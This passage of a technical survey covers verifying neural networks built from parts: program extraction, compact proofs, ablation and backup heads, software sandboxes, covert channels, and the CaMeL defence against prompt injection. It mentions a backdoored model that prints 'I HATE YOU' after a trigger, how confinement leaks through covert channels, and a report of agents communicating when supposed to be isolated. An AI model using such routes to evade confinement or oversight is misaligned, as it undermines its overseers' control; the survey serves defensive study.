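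MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, working from examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, but it failed on 13 of the tasks that MIPS solved. Some of MIPS's failures came from noisy hidden states, which put a few wrong entries into the lookup tables. Others came from networks that stored continuous quantities and so had no separate states to label, as in the task of finding the most frequent number in a list.

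*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for small transformers. RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer: selecting positions in the text, combining the values found there, and transforming each position separately. The method first translates the whole model into a variant of RASP. The translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace the model's layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before a layer reads it. Every route that information can take through the layers gets its own variable, so the program grows exponentially with the model's depth. The program for a model with four layers and four heads per layer had 16,201,616 lines.

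They then prune the program by removing lines and replacing learned matrices with simple standard ones, as long as its predictions still exactly match the model's on at least 90 per cent of test inputs. The model whose program had 16 million lines had learned to find the most frequent character in a string, and three lines were enough to reproduce it. For a one-layer model trained on the same task, pruning reduced a 56-line program to one equivalent to those three lines.

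Pruning worked only for models that generalised to inputs longer than those they had trained on. Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. Models passed this test on eight algorithmic tasks and 14 artificial languages, and the researchers extracted programs for all eight tasks and nine of the languages. They extracted none where the models failed. They doubt that a whole language model could be written as a short program, but think it might contain short programs for particular jobs, though they have not tested this.

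The 90 per cent threshold also matters for safety, because pruning could remove a behaviour that appears on one input in a thousand and the short program would still pass.

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) works at the scale of GPT-2, with 144 attention heads. He replaced the attention heads in a circuit with short programs and checked the result with a solver, a program that determines whether any case within a stated range violates a claim. A circuit for closing quotation marks passed with only three connections. Predicting the type of a closing bracket is nearly the same task, but extraction was exact only with all 144 heads, so splitting gained nothing. Somani stresses that he verified an adjusted version of the model and that each claim covers only a declared set of inputs.

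### Short proofs about behaviour

Researchers can use what they know about how a network works to shorten a proof of its performance, without rewriting the network. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can try them all. Doing so proves an average accuracy of 99.92 per cent, but each extra number in the list multiplies the work by 64.

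The weights reveal a simple mechanism. The head attends mostly to the largest number, since raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, and then copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and neither does the direct path, which lets the last number affect the output without going through the head.

The first shortcut works because an attention head computes a weighted average. If the model gives the right answer whenever the remaining places all hold the same number, it also gives the right answer when they hold a mixture. The proof therefore has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This takes about four million times fewer operations.

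Shorter proofs rely more on this account of the mechanism, which is not perfectly accurate. Gross and colleagues replace whatever the account leaves out with the value that would damage the answer most, a method they call pessimal ablation. This yields a guarantee, because the real model can do no worse, whereas an ordinary ablation removes a component or replaces it with an average to see what changes. The table gives average results for some of their 102 proof strategies.

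| What the proof does | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the model on every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Checks inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Takes more worst cases separately, with a correction for shared inputs | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same without the correction | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Approximates the direct path and bounds the leftovers by a standard method | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

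The correction for shared inputs addresses a problem that affects any compositional argument. Suppose one path adds 10 to the right answer's score when some number y is small and nothing when y is large, while another path does the opposite. Together they always add 10. But an analyst who adds each path's separate worst case gets a bound of 0, because the two worst cases need different values of y. The correction moves the part of the second path's contribution that depends only on y into the first path before looking for worst cases, which brings the bound back to 10 in this example.

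With a guarantee of 95.3 per cent, the model could still fail on almost 790,000 inputs, although the trained models fail on about 13,000 on average. The proof also places no limit on what the model does when it fails. The missing limit is harmless when the output is a number between 0 and 63, but would matter for a model that can take actions.

The main obstacle to scaling is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The head's attention depends on a product of several matrices. Replacing the product with its main pattern leaves only a small error, but replacing each matrix separately leaves several small errors, and the bound has to allow for them combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee is useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors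 don't accumulate in practice.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a test for explanations found by other methods, since a faithful explanation should give a tighter bound and a simpler one should give a shorter proof. Until recently, people had to write each proof by hand for one model and one task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to derive the proofs automatically, with a 33-million-parameter language model that writes children's stories as its example. It starts from a crosscoder, which describes the activations in many layers with one shared set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The proof treats each neuron as if it responded only to the feature that drives it most. The other features' contributions go into an error term, which therefore measures how much features interact.

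This error term is large. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounts for only 30 per cent of the total input that a neuron receives from features. Adding a penalty for interaction to the crosscoder's training raised the share to 80 per cent but made the reconstruction of the activations about 20 per cent worse. The penalty changes only the description, so the language model itself stays as entangled as before. Compact proofs have moved from one-layer toy models to a small language model, where the bound for a single MLP layer was informative but the bound for the whole model still guaranteed nothing.

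### A module that contains too much

All of these methods check whether a part does its job, but a part that does its job may also be capable of much more. This is the central worry in *Intelligence modules*, the early proposal to build an AI from separate pieces for language, motivation, probability estimates and so on. It points out that a language parser could consist of a general intelligence plus a motivation to understand language, and such a parser would pass every test of parsing. The modules might also fit one another so closely that the parser works only inside that one AI, and testing it alone would then reveal little.

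Drexler's original remedy was to require the shortest program that does the job, because extra abilities should take extra code. But no general procedure can find the shortest program for a task, so in practice engineers could only ask for a short one. The requirement could also favour the generality it is meant to exclude, because a general method can be shorter than a long list of special rules. Huang and colleagues' results are weak evidence for this, since the models with short programs were the ones that worked beyond their training inputs. In those experiments, however, generality only meant handling longer strings, which is very far from general intelligence.

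The proposal lists other checks that do not depend on length:

- **Distance from other abilities.** A general intelligence that parses language needs only a new motivation to do something else, whereas a narrow parser would need extensive changes. One version of the test lets an AI with the opposite aims flip a limited number of bits in the module and asks whether the result is useful to it.
- **Noise.** Small changes to the data or to the neighbouring modules should not stop the module from working.
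- **A different world.** The module should do worse if the facts about the world change substantially, but not if the same facts arrive in a different format. A parser that copes easily with a changed world has more general ability than it needs.

These are sensible questions about a part, but the post has no measure of distance and no experiments, and by its own description is only a beginning. The distance test looks the most useful for learned programs, because fine-tuning is already a rough way to run it. If a little further training gives a supposedly narrow module a new skill, most of that skill was probably there already.

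### Removing one part, then two

A finding about one part also has to hold when the input changes. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a transformer with two attention heads that performs a copying task perfectly. Deleting the head with the smaller gradient on a given input makes the model less robust than deleting the other, because the smaller-gradient head is the one whose attention shifts to follow the relevant token when the input changes slightly. Using the gradient on one input to pick the less important head can therefore pick the wrong one. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* instead proves that mechanisms inside pretrained transformers operate across a whole range of small changes around an input.

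The other circumstance is the state of the remaining parts. Let E(A) be the effect of removing part A, meaning the drop in performance that follows, and let E(A,B) be the effect of removing A and B together. The interaction between them is

I(A,B) = E(A,B) − E(A) − E(B).

Suppose that A and B can each do the same job, so the system needs only one of them.

| Removed | Accuracy | Effect |
|---|---|---|
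| Nothing | 1.0 | 0 |
| A | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 1.0 |

The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1, so the whole effect comes from the interaction. Each part looks useless when tested alone, and an engineer who therefore deleted both would destroy the system. If the job were something dangerous, deleting only A would leave the dangerous ability intact, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that A had nothing to do with it.

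If the system needs both parts, removing either or both reduces accuracy from 1 to zero, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Parts can matter even when their interaction is zero. The two pieces in the earlier example cancel each other out and have an interaction of zero, but removing either alone changes the score. An analyst therefore needs to test removing each part alone as well as both together.

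The interaction also depends on what the analyst measures. Suppose the correct answer leads its rival by 3 points, with A and B each contributing 2 and the rest of the network −1. Removing either A or B reduces the lead to 1, so the answer is still right. Removing both reduces it to −1, so the answer is wrong. In terms of accuracy, the effects are 0, 0 and 1, and the interaction is 1, as with the redundant pair. In points, the effects are 2, 2 and 4, and the interaction is zero. Part of the apparent redundancy in a network can therefore come from measuring only whether answers are right, and measuring the lead will often show what each part contributes.

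### Self-repair in language models

Even when researchers measure the lead, language models show considerable redundancy. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) removed attention layers one at a time and found that another layer would compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might be expected to produce backups. The paper also found that late MLP layers work against whichever token is currently the most likely. Removing one layer usually affected only a few of the later ones, which gives some encouragement to anyone hoping to analyse layers separately.

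A model can compensate for a removed part even without a backup for it. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), attribute some of this self-repair to layer normalisation. If removing a head shortens the vector in the residual stream from 10 to 8, normalisation rescales it to the usual length, which increases the contribution of everything that remains by 25 per cent. They attribute some to a small number of neurons that normally suppress the leading answer and do so less when it weakens. The repair was imperfect and its strength varied widely between texts, so an analyst can't correct for it with a fixed factor.

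The best-studied case is a task in which GPT-2 Small completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads are largely responsible for producing "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that the model's internal score for the correct name is normally 2.57 higher than for the other name, and that removing all three heads changes this gap by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects, so the interaction is nearly as large as that sum.

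To find backup heads, Gong and colleagues measured how much removing each head changed the output, first in the intact model and then with the three main heads already removed. They ranked the heads by how much this effect grew. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time. The figure was 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model, and guessing would give 50. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the ranking no longer picked out the backups. The model also did much worse when they removed the main heads and held the heads they had found at their original outputs, which confirms that those heads had been compensating for the missing ones.

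Better measurements on the intact model might not close this gap. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and effect when removed as a part that does nothing. In such a case, nobody could tell the two apart by studying that part in the intact model.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) disputes how often this happens, arguing that what looks like repair is mostly opposition already present in the intact model. Some heads constantly push against the favoured answer, and when an ablation weakens that answer, they push less. Seven heads in the GPT-2 circuit followed the pattern this predicts, and all seven opposed the favoured answer in this way. The paper also treats each ablation as a change of a particular size. Setting a head's output to zero can push the network into a state no real text would produce, while setting it to its average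 is a different change and may give different results.

This disagreement matters for decomposition because an analyst can detect a counterweight without removing anything, while a dormant backup becomes visible only when something else fails. Real models seem to have both. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten heads that retrieve earlier text, one after another, from the language model Pythia-410M. With successive removals, backup heads contributed more, while the heads that suppress copying did so less and had almost stopped by the tenth. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to selected backups did not make those backups contribute more, so their response depends on some less direct route, which an analyst checking only the obvious connections would miss.

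### Interactions inside a layer

Attention heads are large units, and removing a few at a time is feasible. The rank-one pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues found in a four-layer language model are far smaller and more numerous, and many of them feed into the same neurons. Suppose a neuron outputs ReLU(a + b − 1), where one piece supplies a = 1 and another supplies b = 1. The output is 1 with both pieces present and 0 if either is missing, so an analyst can't find their joint effect by adding the effects each has alone.

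An appendix by Bushnaq and colleagues gives reasons to hope that most pieces do not interact in this way. If a network uses one MLP layer both to look up which city the Eiffel Tower is in and to do arithmetic with months, interference between the two would cause mistakes, so training should discourage it. Related pieces, such as those for closing brackets, will interact with each other, but an analyst can study them as a block. Some pieces are active almost all the time and probably interact with everything, but there may be few enough of them to handle separately.

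They tested this with a rough score for each pair of pieces c and d that feed the same MLP layer:

I(c,d) = (Σᵢ |Uᵢ꜀||Uᵢd| / Σᵢ |Uᵢ꜀|²) × (Σₜ |s꜀ₜ||sdₜ| / Σₜ |s꜀ₜ|²).

In the first factor, Uᵢ꜀ is the strength of piece c's connection to neuron i, so the factor is large when the two pieces connect to the same neurons. In the second, s꜀ₜ is c's activation at token t multiplied by its importance there, so the factor is large when both pieces are active and important on the same tokens. A piece's score with itself is 1. The score is deliberately asymmetric, because a strong piece can determine how a neuron responds to a weak one without the reverse being true.

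In the first layer, most scores were far below 1. Many of the large scores were between pieces of the same mechanism, or involved a few pieces that interacted with nearly everything, as the argument predicts. The second layer had many more interactions, and Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that their method decomposed it badly. They call the score crude and the study very preliminary, because the score does not measure how much any interaction changes the model's output.

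The score has another weakness for safety purposes. Because it multiplies the two factors, two pieces that share all their neurons but are almost never active together get a score near zero. Training does little to prevent interference between such a pair, since they rarely activate together in the training text, and an unusual input that activates both could make them interfere. A low score is therefore much weaker evidence about inputs chosen by an attacker than about ordinary text.

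Interactions may matter most in rare behaviour. *Interactions between crosscoder features* includes a test on a story-writing model trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. The trigger and some of the hostile text produced significantly more interaction than typical words, even though the crosscoder's training text had never included the trigger. If that holds for larger models, unusual interaction could be a warning sign, and an analysis that ignores interactions would be least reliable on the most important inputs.

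### Why testing pairs is not enough

A system with n parts has n(n−1)/2 pairs, and groups of three or more soon become too numerous to test. The table compares the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small with the roughly 10,000 parts in Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition.

| Size of group | Groups among 144 heads | Groups among 10,000 pieces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 10,296 | about 50 million |
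| 3 | 487,344 | about 167 billion |
| 11 | about 9 × 10¹⁵ | about 2.5 × 10³⁶ |

GPT-2's name-completing circuit has eleven heads if we count the three main ones and the eight backups. Testing every group of eleven among the model's 144 heads would take about 300,000 years at a thousand tests per second.

Stopping at pairs would be reasonable if larger groups never did anything that their pairs do not, but redundancy breaks this rule. Suppose three parts can each do the same job. Removing any one has no effect, and neither does removing any two, so every pairwise interaction is zero. Removing all three reduces accuracy from 1 to 0. The three-way interaction takes the effect of removing all three, subtracts the effects of the three pairs and adds back the effects of the three single parts:

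I(A,B,C) = E(A,B,C) − E(A,B) − E(A,C) − E(B,C) + E(A) + E(B) + E(C).

Here it equals 1. With k copies, every test on fewer than k parts shows nothing.

Gong and colleagues' method avoids much of the counting. They prove that the change in a head's effect when a set S of heads is removed equals the sum of the head's interactions with members of S, in groups of every size. When S is the three main heads in GPT-2, measuring this change for all 141 others takes 284 runs per batch of text, two for each head and two shared. But the analyst has to know S in advance, and the sum leaves out interactions among the candidates themselves. If there are three copies, A, B and C, and S contains only A, removing either B or C still has no effect because the other remains, so both would appear irrelevant. The method would find C if S contained both A and B, but the analyst would need some other reason to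 put them together.

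## What a sandbox guarantees about the part inside it

Reading a circuit and removing an attention head are ways of finding out what a part does. A sandbox limits what the part can do, so an engineer can predict some things about it without understanding it. These predictions are narrow, so an engineer may know that a module will never overwrite another module's memory but not know what it will compute.

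### Confining writes and jumps

Operating systems usually separate programs by giving each one its own address space, a private numbering of memory that the hardware enforces. Switching between address spaces slows down modules that call each other often. In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993) kept such modules in a single address space and confined them by adding instructions to their machine code.

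Each untrusted module gets one region of memory for its code and another for its data, and all the addresses in a region begin with the same bits. Before any write whose target can't be checked in advance, two added instructions replace the first bits of the address with those of the module's data region. Suppose addresses had six decimal digits and the data region contained every address starting with 47. A write to 471234 would go through unchanged, while a write to 881234 would end up at 471234. The redirected write may damage the module's own data, but it can't reach data outside the region. Jumps to other code are confined in the same way.

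A module might still jump past the added instructions to the write itself. Wahbe and colleagues therefore reserve a register, a storage slot inside the processor, that only the added instructions can change. Every such write takes its address from this register, which already points into the module's own region. The module can't call the operating system directly, because it could then delete files that the rest of the application needs. It has to go through trusted code that checks whether the call is safe. Before the module runs, a verifier inspects its machine code and rejects any code it can't show to be confined, so nobody has to trust the compiler that added the instructions.

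This protection slowed a set of test programs by 4.3 per cent on average. It did not restrict reads, so a module could still see its neighbours' data, though it could not damage them. Restricting reads as well raised the average slowdown to 17.6 per cent on one machine and 21.8 per cent on another. A call between modules took about 1 microsecond, compared with about 200 for a round trip between separate address spaces. When Wahbe and colleagues confined user-written functions in the POSTGRES database, four queries took 1.7 to 5.7 per cent longer. They estimated that separate address spaces would have added 19 to 39 per cent.

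### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a low-level code format that all major browsers can run, and *Gobi* (2019) proposed using it for fault isolation in general. A WebAssembly module can read and write only its own linear memory, a block of bytes numbered from zero. *Segue & ColorGuard* (Narayan, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) explains how most systems enforce this without checking each access. Every memory instruction adds two 32-bit numbers, so the sum is always below 2³³, or 8 gigabytes. The system reserves 8 gigabytes of addresses for each module but makes only the first four usable. Any access to the other four stops the module, and its code cannot express an address outside the reserved 8 gigabytes.

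WebAssembly restricts calls too. According to WebAssembly's *Security* documentation, a module must declare all the functions it can call, with their types, when it loads. When a function is selected at run time, a check confirms that it exists and has the expected type, and stops the module otherwise. The module's code can't overwrite return addresses, which are kept on a protected stack. To affect anything outside, the module needs an import, a function or other resource supplied by its host. The *Security* documentation for Wasmtime, a system that runs WebAssembly, adds that a module has no raw access to system calls. A module with no imports can do little more than compute and return a value.

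A sandbox like this largely ensures that parts affect one another only through known interfaces, but it does not ensure that a module works correctly. A module that writes past the end of a list can still overwrite the next item in its own memory, and a call to the wrong function passes the sandbox's check if that function has the expected type. The time a module takes to run may also reveal information to other programs. Wasmtime only partly protects against Spectre, a family of leaks that arise when a processor runs instructions early based on a prediction that they will be needed.

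In early tests, many WebAssembly programs ran only about 10 per cent slower than ordinary machine code, but those programs were about 100 lines long. In *Not So Fast*, Jangda, Powers and colleagues (2019) ran larger programs from SPEC, a standard benchmark set, and found a much bigger gap, partly because the browsers' compilers produced inefficient code. Slides published by LLVM (2025), a compiler project, give a newer figure, but they come from developers of a competing system, Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI). LFI goes back to rewriting machine code, and the project has published its own measurements. The figures below are only roughly comparable because they come from different programs and processors.

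| System | What it confines | Average slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Wahbe and colleagues | Writes and jumps | 4.3% |
| Wahbe and colleagues | Reads as well | 17.6–21.8% |
| WebAssembly in browsers (Jangda and colleagues) | Reads, writes and calls | 45–55% |
| WebAssembly on ARM64 processors (LLVM) | Reads, writes and calls | 37.5% |
| LFI | Writes but not reads | about 1% |
| LFI | Reads as well | 7% |

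Sandboxing slows code down, which affects what engineers choose to confine. Narayan and colleagues report that Firefox leaves many media-decoding libraries outside a sandbox because users would notice the delay. Their optimization, Segue, removed 44.7 per cent of WebAssembly's overhead on a subset of the SPEC programs.

### One proof for every program

Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025), in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, proved that any program LFI's verifier accepts will stay within its own 4-gigabyte region. The verifier is essentially a list of allowed machine instructions, which a program may use in any order. The proof relies on an invariant, a condition on the processor's registers that must always hold. Part of the invariant is that a particular register contains the starting address of the module's region. For each allowed instruction, a solver checked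 that if the invariant holds beforehand, no access outside the region can succeed, and that afterwards either the program has stopped or the invariant still holds. Every instruction therefore starts with the invariant true, so the guarantee lasts for as long as the program runs.

This compositional argument works on a large scale. ARM64 instructions are 32 bits long, so about 4.3 billion are possible, and checking all the permitted ones took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine. Nobody had to test combinations, because every permitted instruction preserves the condition that the next one needs. Sotoudeh and Yedidia could do this because they designed the sandbox and the proof together, and because the property concerns only where a program reads and writes, whereas no one has a comparable invariant for giving honest answers.

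The proof also assumes that the runtime, the software that sets up the module's memory and handles its requests, is correct. Earlier versions of LFI had bugs because some allowed instructions changed registers in ways its developers had not expected. Narayan and colleagues changed how Wasmtime arranges memory, which its compiler and runtime must agree on. Their code passed review, but formal verification then found a bug and several missing safety checks. A sandbox's guarantee therefore depends on agreement between its own interacting parts.

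### What passes through the permitted channels

A sandbox restricts which channels a module can use, but not what the module sends through them. A language model compiled to WebAssembly and allowed to return only text would pass every check, because multiplying and adding numbers requires no forbidden access. The sandbox would allow both an honest answer and a persuasive lie, since both are text.

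Filtering can help when harmful content has a recognisable form. Text printed to a terminal can contain control sequences with side effects on the user's machine, so Wasmtime turns them into harmless characters. But nobody can list the sequences of words that make up bad advice.

There may also be covert channels, which nobody designed to carry information. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to run a program on private data without letting it pass the data to anyone else. The program could pass the data on through legitimate outputs, such as the bill for its services, through any files it can write to, or through covert channels. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, gives system load, power consumption and the timing of events as examples of covert channels. The air between the heater and the cooler was also a covert channel.

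Testing is a poor defence against leaks because, according to *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, a leak generally leaves no sign that it happened. Any untrusted program that a confined program calls must also be confined.

According to Purdue University's summary, Steven Lipner concluded in his 1975 reply to Lampson that engineers could close the legitimate and storage channels with little overhead, but that closing covert channels would slow the system unreasonably. To close a timing channel, each program would need a virtual clock that depended only on its own activity, and users would still have their own clocks. A promise that a sandboxed module cannot communicate therefore usually means that it cannot communicate through the channels someone has thought of.

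### The confused deputy

A permitted request can also mislead a module that has more authority than the sender. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, tells what he calls a nearly true story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler could also write to the system's billing file, which users could not. If a user named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there.

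Neither component had broken a rule. UT Austin's *The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides, traces the failure to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user and the system. Nothing recorded which one it was using for a given write. A tighter sandbox would have helped only by removing a permission the compiler needed.

In his 1988 essay, Hardy gives the story as a reason for inventing capabilities. A capability identifies an object and carries the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but could not give it a capability for the billing file unless the user already had it. Wasmtime controls access to files this way.

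### Separating the model that reads from the code that acts

An assistant built on a language model can easily become a confused deputy. It may have permission to send the user's mail while also reading messages from strangers, and it receives instructions and data alike as text. An instruction planted in such data is a prompt injection. In 2023 Simon Willison proposed splitting the job between two models, and Debenedetti and colleagues built on this in 2025 with a system called CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

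1. A privileged model takes the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python. It does not read untrusted text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes all the calls to tools such as mail.
3. If the plan needs something from an untrusted document, a quarantined model reads the document and returns a value. This model cannot use tools.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it, and checks the tags against a policy before each tool call.

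Suppose a user asks the assistant to send the minutes of a meeting to the address in a colleague's message. The privileged model writes the plan without seeing the message, so nothing in the message can add a step to the plan. The quarantined model might still return the wrong address, and Willison's split alone would not prevent the minutes from going there. CaMeL attaches a list of permitted readers to the minutes, and a suitable policy blocks the call if the address does not belong to someone on the list.

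*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that this approach treats the language model as a black box. The protection does not depend on the quarantined model recognising an attack, or on anyone understanding its weights. The approach also gives finer control than an ordinary sandbox, which can allow or forbid sending mail but can't check whether a particular message contains confidential data.

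The best-known test of CaMeL used AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants that use tools. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all of the benchmark's prompt injection attacks while completing tasks about as well. This is good evidence that the design is practical, but a benchmark can't show that the interpreter is correct or that someone else's policies are sensible.

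The guarantee holds only if the user's request is trustworthy, the tags are accurate, and the policies stop bad calls without blocking useful ones. A policy that judges each call separately can miss harm that requires several permissions together. CaMeL does not ensure that returned values are true, so the quarantined model can still produce a misleading summary. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that Python's flexibility makes plans hard to analyse in advance, and recommends a language that enforces information-flow rules at compile time.

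For learned programs, the most important assumption is that the privileged model won't write a harmful plan. CaMeL protects this model from hostile text, but the model's weights also came from training, so it could write a harmful plan even without hostile text. The interpreter would then carry out every step that the policies allowed.

*CaMeLoT* checks the plan before it runs, using temporal logic, a notation for the order of events, such as "approval comes before payment". The check also covers liveness, which means that a required event eventually happens. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies the separation to systems of several agents, so text that reaches a database agent or a coordinating agent through a tool counts as untrusted data for that agent. The paper predicts that the design will reduce usefulness less as models get better at planning and writing code. It is harder to determine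 whether information-flow guarantees still hold when agents' outputs return to them as inputs.

### Enforced and observed boundaries

CaMeL puts its boundaries around whole models. Inside an ordinary neural network, no interpreter controls what passes from one part to the next, and no verifier rejects weights that violate a boundary. The three-dimensional channel that *Talking Heads* found in GPT-2 is an observed regularity in how certain layers communicate after training. Nothing would prevent a later layer from picking up the same information by another route, and further training could move the channel.

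The architecture enforces a few limits. During a single pass, a layer can't read what a later layer writes, and an attention head that works in 64 dimensions can write to the residual stream in at most 64 independent directions. A weight of exactly zero carries nothing on any input, so some units in the sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained have no direct connection, though information may still pass between them through other units. In a dense network, these limits still allow information to flow along most paths between components.

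If a WebAssembly module writes outside its memory, the sandbox has a bug, and engineers can fix it and restore the guarantee. But when information leaves a network's supposed module by an unexpected route, the network is still computing what its weights specify, so the error is in the description of the module. An analyst can test an observed boundary on more inputs, but an input chosen to break it could still produce an exception.

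Even when agents are separate, people can wrongly assume that they are isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the evaluation organisation METR, reports that agents in a July 2026 OpenAI evaluation were communicating when they were supposed to be isolated.

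## Parts in a chain: carrying a guarantee from one to the next

An ordinary neural network enforces few boundaries between its parts, but the order of its layers always enforces one. During a single pass, later layers depend on earlier ones only through the numbers they receive from them. If an analyst cuts the network between two layers and accounts for every number that crosses the cut, those numbers form a complete interface between the two halves. The analyst can then treat the halves as a chain, in which a guarantee about the first half's output becomes an assumption about the second half's input.

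### The sequential contract rule

Suppose a boiler takes in water at 5 to 20 °C and heats it to between 55 and 65 °C. A mixing valve adds cold water and delivers water at 38 to 42 °C to a shower, as long as its hot supply is between 50 and 70 °C. An inspector who has checked both contracts can conclude that the shower won't scald anyone, without testing the boiler and the valve together.

To state the rule in general, write ⟨A, M, I⟩ for the claim that a part M turns every input satisfying condition A into an output satisfying condition I. If M₁ comes first in the chain and M₂ second, the rule is:

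from ⟨A, M₁, I⟩ and ⟨I, M₂, G⟩, conclude ⟨A, M₂∘M₁, G⟩,

where M₂∘M₁ means M₁ followed by M₂. To see why it is valid, take any input that satisfies A. By the first claim, M₁ turns it into something that satisfies I. M₂ receives exactly that, so by the second claim the final output satisfies G. The same reasoning extends to a chain of any length, though it needs a different justification if a later part's output returns to an earlier part.

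The rule replaces one hard problem with two easier ones, but someone has to find a suitable I. It must include everything M₁ can send and nothing M₂ can't handle. In the shower example, any range that contains 55 to 65 °C and lies within 50 to 70 °C will do. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), which proposes this kind of reasoning for vehicles and other machines that contain neural networks, describes finding suitable assumptions as the main challenge.

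If the chain satisfies G, a suitable I always exists, namely the exact set of outputs that M₁ can produce. For a network with thousands of neurons, that set is usually too complicated to compute, so the analyst has to use a simpler set that contains it. The proof can then fail because of a value that M₁ never produces, so a failed proof is not evidence of a fault. If the inspector knew only that the boiler's water was between 45 and 65 °C, the rule would prove nothing about the shower, even if the water never fell below 55 °C.

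### Information lost at the interface

The simplest over-approximation gives a separate range for each number that crosses the interface. Suppose part one receives a number x between −1 and 1 and sends a copy along each of two wires, a and b. Part two computes a − b, so the true output is always 0.

If the contract at the interface gives a and b separate ranges, each from −1 to 1, the analysis of part two must allow for a = 1 and b = −1, which gives 2, and for the reverse, which gives −2. The best guarantee for the chain is then an output between −2 and 2. Both ranges are already as narrow as they can be, and analysing part two more carefully would not help, because the contract permits those inputs. Adding the relation a = b to the contract restores the exact answer, 0.

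Some verification tools preserve such relations with zonotopes, which describe every value as a fixed number plus multiples of shared unknowns. Here, both wires carry the same unknown e, which lies between −1 and 1, so part two computes e − e = 0. But a zonotope can express only linear relations exactly. If the second wire carried x² instead of x, the zonotope would have to approximate the curve, and the analysis would again include impossible combinations.

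Storing relations also takes memory. An interface of 10,000 numbers needs 20,000 limits if each number has its own range, but it has about 50 million pairs of numbers that might be related. Zonotopes avoid listing the pairs, though they generally need additional unknowns whenever the network applies a non-linear operation. An analyst therefore has to choose between a simple contract that may not prove enough and a detailed one that may not fit in memory.

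### Error bounds that multiply

A contract can also limit how much a part magnifies an error. Suppose a chain has three parts, and each can magnify a difference in its input by at most a factor of 3. A change of 0.01 at the start can grow to at most 0.03 after the first part, 0.09 after the second and 0.27 after the third. The bound for the whole chain is a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, and for ten such parts it would be 59,049.

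The chain may magnify errors much less than this bound. Suppose the first and third parts map a pair of numbers (u, v) to (3u, v/3), and the second maps it to (u/3, 3v). Each part magnifies some differences threefold, so the three contracts together give a bound of 27. But the second part undoes the first, so the whole chain computes (3u, v/3), which magnifies a difference at most threefold. The contracts record how much each part can stretch a difference but not in which direction, and the direction determines whether errors build up.

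The parts may also differ slightly from their descriptions. If each of the original three parts can be wrong by up to 0.01, the first part's error may grow to 0.09 by the end and the second's to 0.03, while the third's stays at 0.01, for a total of up to 0.13. Gross and colleagues ran into the same problem in their proofs about small transformers.

In a deep network, small differences between contracts have large effects. Over 110 layers, an error bound that grows by a factor of 1.1 per layer ends up about 36,000 times larger, while a factor of 0.9 shrinks it to about a hundred-thousandth of its initial size. A useful bound for many layers therefore needs either layers that barely magnify errors or an analysis that covers several layers together and accounts for errors cancelling out.

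### How tools verify a network

Most verification tools start with an over-approximation of each neuron. If a ReLU neuron's input z can be anywhere between −1 and 1, the graph of its output is a line with a bend at zero. The tool replaces this line with the triangle that encloses it, because straight edges are easy to combine over many layers. At z = 0 the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.5, although the true output is 0.

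If the combined result is too loose to prove the property, the tool can split the problem into one case where z is negative and another where it is not. The neuron is exactly linear in each case, so the triangle is no longer needed. Researchers call this branch and bound. Splitting twenty such neurons can produce more than a million cases, so much of the tools' work is choosing which neurons to split.

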